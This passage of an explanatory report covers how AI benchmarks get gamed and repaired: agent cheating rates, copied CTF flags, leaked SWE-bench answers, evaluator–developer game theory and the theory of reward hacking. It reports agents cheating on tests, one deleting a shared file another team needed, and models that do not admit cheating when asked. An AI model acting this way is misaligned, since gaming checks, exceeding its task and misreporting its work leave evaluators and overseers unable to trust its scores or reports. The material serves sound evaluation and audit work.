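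Gray Swan's average can hide large differences between scenarios. A rate of 8 percent could mean that a model always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than inflated scores. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a good reason not to trust the agent with shared files, but it isn't evidence that the agent's score on a mathematics test is too high. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent also doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an answer file on a different benchmark.

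Comparing runs with and without the shortcut on the benchmark itself gives a better estimate. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that an agent with web access solved 24.1 percent of the puzzles in NYU CTF Bench, another hacking benchmark, compared with 12.6 percent for the original agent. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. Some of the improvement may have come from legitimate research, so the designer also has to read the logs to see what the agent looked up.

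Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability score.

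## Changing the rules and testing again

A designer who decides that a shortcut counts against a test has to repair the test or retire it. The right repair depends on where the fault is. For example, hiding the tasks won't fix a grader that accepts an empty message, because an empty message will pass the hidden tasks too.

| Repair | Fault it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the payoff | The scoring formula rewards the wrong behaviour, such as guessing | New scores aren't comparable with old ones |
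| Add a second measure | The score counts only one kind of failure | Someone has to decide how to combine the two |
| Randomise | A fixed schedule or a memorised answer is enough | Noisier scores, so more runs |
| Keep the tasks private | Developers train for the published tasks and neglect everything else | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Remove items | Some items are broken or give away their answers | Fewer items, and uneven coverage |
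| Separate the grader | The entrant can reach the tests or the answers | Engineering work on every task |
| Train every entrant on the same data first | Some developers have prepared for the test more than others | Computing time, and access to every model |
| Retire the test | The answers are public, or too many items are faulty | A new test, and no link to past results |

A small change to the payoffs may not be enough. In the invented fighting game, raising the payoff for varied play against a defender from 6 to 8 stopped the repeated kick from being dominant, but it is still the better choice against anyone who attacks more than half the time. Raising that payoff to 10 would make the kick better only against players who attack more than two-thirds of the time.

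Randomising works only if it changes what the shortcut relies on. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built GENSTRAT, a program that generates new two-player betting games on demand, and had twelve language models play over 40,000 matches. A model can't memorise games created after its training, but it can still learn a habit that works in all of them, as the video model did with the VSI-Bench templates.

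### Giving every entrant the same preparation

Most language model benchmarks include only test questions, so each developer decides how much to train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses a fix called tune-before-test, in which the organiser trains every model on the same task data before scoring it.

In their mathematical model, each developer has a model of a certain quality and can pay for extra training to raise its score. The reward depends only on rank. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing only its own. If any developer can overtake the model above it for less than the higher rank is worth, no equilibrium exists in which each developer does a fixed amount of training. If overtaking costs too much for everyone, the only equilibrium is that nobody does extra training, and the ranking then matches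 the models' quality.

Shared training makes overtaking harder because each further step adds less to the score. Chen and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 family on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They estimate that a developer could change the ranking with 18 extra training steps if the organiser did no shared training, but would need 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps. They got the second number by extending curves fitted to only 3,000 steps, so we can conclude little more from it than that overtaking becomes very hard.

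Giving every entrant the same training also teaches them the test's shortcuts. Brown and colleagues' model learned many of the answers in VSI-Bench from the other questions alone. The designer should therefore fix questions that can be answered by such shortcuts before providing the training.

### Why a repaired test needs a fresh search

A repair can change which strategy scores best, but the new one may take just as little effort as the old one. EURISKO won again after the organisers changed the rules, and BenchJack could still exploit many of the tasks in benchmarks that a coding agent had patched.

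A silent agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Suppose a new rule required agents to look up the customer's booking before refusing a request. The silent agent would then score 0, but testing it again would not reveal that a script that looks up every booking and then refuses every request could pass the same 19 tasks. That script would take only a few more lines to write than the silent agent.

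*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, 2026) similarly argues that if a developer retrains a model on the prompts that made it fail, an auditor who tries only those prompts can't tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or the model memorised the right responses.

The new search should have at least as large a budget as the old one, and the people or programs running it should know the new rules. The designer should also run the reference entrant again, to check that the repair hasn't simply made the test harder for everyone.

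### The game between evaluator and developer

Keeping tasks private is a common response to developers who train for a test. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse it as a game with three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer, knowing this, chooses which model to release.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

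The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter to people, weighted by how much each one matters. A task can be a single question or a whole dataset. The evaluator knows about only some of the tasks, and the developer may know about others.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing from any ability outside it. Suppose a test covers mathematics and programming, but users also need translation. If time spent on translation leaves less for mathematics, the developer's best choice is to spend none on translation. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed set that leaves something out, there is some missing task, and some weight society could give it, that would make the developer's best choice bad for society. This is a worst case, and the loss may be small if learning to program also makes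 a model better at translation.

In the simplest private test, the evaluator draws one task at random from a list that the developer hasn't seen. The developer has to prepare for every task that might be on the list, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. If the list were published, the developer would instead train to do well on average across the tasks on it. Keeping the list private can even give the developer a reason to prepare for tasks the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer believes they might come up.

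How well this works depends on how closely the developer's beliefs match what matters. Truong and colleagues prove that the evaluator's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4*B* × TV.

Here *B* is the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the developer's beliefs into the true weights. If five abilities matter equally, and the developer gives one a 40 percent chance of being tested and the others 15 percent each, TV is 0.2 and the bound is 0.8*B*. The loss can never exceed *B*, so this guarantee is weak. A slightly tighter proof halves the bound to 2*B* × TV, or 0.4*B* here.

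### What leaks over repeated rounds

A score based on one task is too noisy for a leaderboard, so an evaluator will want to use more tasks and to repeat the test. If the developer sees the tasks after each round, it gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask and can train for that. With *N* tasks in total and *m* revealed so far, Truong and colleagues' bound on the loss is

4*Bm*/(*m* + *N*).

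The table shows this bound after ten rounds when *N* is 1,000. The last column is the standard error of one round's score, assuming each task is a single pass-or-fail question that the model has a 50% chance of passing.

| Tasks per round | Tasks revealed | Bound on the loss | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.19*B* | 22 points |
| 20 | 200 | 0.67*B* | 11 points |
| 50 | 500 | 1.33*B* | 7 points |

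Using 5 tasks per round instead of 20 cuts the bound by more than two-thirds, but it makes the variance of the score about four times as large and so doubles the standard error. The bound in the last row is no use, because the loss can't be more than *B*. It stops being informative once the evaluator has revealed a third of the tasks, which takes 17 rounds at 20 tasks per round. (The tighter proof halves these bounds too, and remains informative until *m* reaches *N*.)

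The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The developer knows about all *N* tasks and chooses the model with the highest expected score.
- Before the first round, it believes the evaluator draws tasks in proportion to how much they matter.
- It holds this belief as firmly as if it had already seen *N* tasks. The theorem as printed gives the belief the weight of only one task, but the proof needs *N*. With a weight of one, the bound would be uninformative after a single revealed task.
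- The evaluator draws from the same distribution in every round.

*N* also includes tasks that nobody has thought of, so a designer can't calculate the bound for a real test. The bound is more useful as a guide to the trade-off between noise and leakage.

The developer is learning the distribution that the tasks come from, so drawing new tasks from it doesn't solve the problem. The evaluator also has to look for abilities that its tasks miss, for example through user reports, and add tasks for them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro and an evaluator that initially knew of four out of eight skills. Without such corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. Real evaluators may be slow to make these corrections. HELM, a large public benchmark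 collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Truong and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round. With 1,000 tasks, and an evaluator that replaces a tenth of its distribution each round, the result is about 5 pass-or-fail questions. The formula adds the variance of the score to the loss, which gives noise little weight. Five questions leave a standard error of 22 points, which is too large to rank similar models, so a leaderboard would need far more questions and would have to accept more leakage.

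### Keeping tasks private in practice

An evaluator testing a model that only its developer can run has traditionally had to send the developer the questions or persuade it to hand over the model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" method that avoids both. The model and the questions go into a protected computing environment, which gives each side cryptographic evidence that the other can't see its data.

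Keeping a test private protects the questions from the developer, but it doesn't show that the questions are good. Outsiders found many of the faults in AI benchmarks by running their own entrants through the graders or reading the code, which they can't do with a private test. An evaluator can partly make up for this by giving an independent auditor access to the tasks and grader and publishing the auditor's report.

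### How much a clean result proves

A proof covers every strategy in a stated set. The algebra for the Brier score covers every forecast an entrant could report, and an exact solution of a small game covers every way of playing it. Both results hold only if the test's software follows the rules as written.

A failed search is much weaker evidence, because it limits only what that searcher could find with that budget. Suppose an automated attacker makes 40 independent attempts to find an exploit and they all fail. If each attempt had a 7.2 percent chance of success, all 40 would fail only 5 percent of the time, so the designer can be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 7.2 percent. But a different attacker, or the same one with ten times the budget, might succeed easily, as the optimised constant reply did on AlpacaEval after simpler ones had failed.

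The value of a clean result depends on how often the search would find an exploit if there were one. Suppose the designer initially thinks the test has a 50 percent chance of containing an exploit. If the search finds 80 percent of exploits, a clean result lowers that probability to 17 percent. If it finds only 20 percent of them, the probability is still 44 percent. The designer can estimate the search's success rate by planting known flaws in copies of the test and counting how many the search finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

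### Can a scoring rule be safe against every strategy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an increase in a proxy score can never reduce the true objective. They studied policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A proxy is hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders:

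*J*proxy(π) > *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) < *J*true(π′),

where *J* is a policy's average total reward. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, it has eight possible policies. Across those eight, a proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

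Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the second. Without randomness, any policy that scores lower on the proxy scores at least one point lower, and cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for that loss. Randomness allows the proxy score to fall by a tiny amount while cleaning the kitchen still adds a full point.

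Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score.

The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If we plot these frequencies as a point for each policy, the policies that act with some randomness fill a solid region. From inside the region, a small change to the policy can move the point in any direction. So unless the proxy and the true objective rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. Considering only policies with high proxy scores, or only those that act almost predictably, doesn't help, because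 their points still include a small solid region.

Limiting the robot to a finite list of policies does help. Skalse and colleagues prove that every such list has at least one useful proxy that is unhackable without giving the same ranking as the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this proof. The theorem fails if all the policies lie on a straight line. For example, if the policies differ only in how often the robot cleans the attic, any reward must rise steadily with that frequency, fall steadily, or stay the same, so a proxy can only match the true ranking, reverse it, or treat all the policies as equal.

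The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, but the designer's own proxy may not be safe. The robot has only eight policies, so all 28 pairs are easy to check. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its proxy is unhackable on a list of just two policies, the one that scores best on the proxy and a reference policy, so the guarantee doesn't cover any others.

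Benchmark designers can rarely restrict entrants to a short list. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and developers can adjust the models in very small steps. A designer therefore can't expect a scoring formula to be unhackable unless it ranks entrants exactly as the true objective would.

A hackable score can still be a good one. A proxy that gives 0.99 points instead of 1 for cleaning the kitchen is hackable, but a robot that maximises it will still clean the whole house. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackable condition too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking should say how low the true reward has to fall. The definition of a cheap winning strategy includes such a limit, since it requires the entrant's ability to be below a stated level, so a scoring rule can be hackable and still have no cheap winning strategy.

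### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair SWE-bench by removing problems. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of AI coding ability, but on 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that others do the same.

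The first reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required details that the task didn't specify, such as a particular function name.
- In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the task never mentioned.
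- Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

These problems were unusually hard, so 59.4 percent isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. That figure represents 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. An honest entrant that couldn't solve any of those 82 would score at most 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

The second reason was that models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems. OpenAI doesn't say how much this raised their scores. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by only 6.0 points in the previous six months.

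The two faults made each other worse. One problem's tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes during training. An equally good programmer who hadn't read the notes would probably have failed. OpenAI could have removed the faulty problems, but it couldn't remove the answers to the others from what models had already learned.

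Evaluators can keep using a flawed benchmark instead of retiring it. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still reports results on 484 of the problems. Readers can then compare new results with older ones, and the label is a warning not to rely on small differences.

### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a full audit that found 15 to 24 percent of the benchmark's tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because some models had copied the fix from the project's history. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. The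 agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76 when DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro.

In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the whole set was broken.

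*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and moved the grading into a clean environment. The strongest systems now solve nearly all the tasks, so only a harder subset can separate them, though the full set still separates weaker ones. The new rules stop agents from looking up fixes during the test, but agents may still have memorised them in training. Yao and colleagues found that DeepSWE's tests pass a lot of faulty work, so it isn't a safe alternative either. An organisation that replaces a benchmark should therefore audit the new one before recommending it.

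### A one-page audit record

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would list what reviewers checked and removed, any hidden requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra wants companies to do the same for their internal benchmarks, because outsiders can't check those scores at all.

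The record should also state the budget for each search, because "no exploit found" means little without it. It should include a date for the next test, since new entrants may find shortcuts that earlier ones missed. Automatic audits make retesting easier. Yao and colleagues designed TestJack so that anyone can rerun it as new agents appear. The record below is for an invented test of customer service agents.

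| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | Version 2.1, 400 tasks |
| Claim | A high score shows that an agent can handle airline customers' requests |
| Reference entrant | Agent R, 61%. Three airline staff judged 50 of its conversations competent |
| Analysis on paper | Refusing every request should score 12% |
| Floor score | 14%, from an agent that outputs all the data. Seven trivial entrants tried, one to ten runs each |
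| Hidden information | 17% without the customer's messages, after training on four-fifths of the tasks |
| Search for exploits | 40 attempts at $25 each found one exploit. After the repair, 40 new attempts found none |
| Grader | People read 100 passes and 100 failures, and found 4 and 7 wrong |
| Leaderboard | One entry per developer each month. Two identical copies scored 2 points apart |
| Known shortcuts | On 9 tasks, an agent can pass without looking up the booking. Scores without these tasks appear alongside the main ones |
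| Not checked | Whether models saw the tasks in training |
| Next test | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the tasks, grader or rules change or an entrant scores above 80% |
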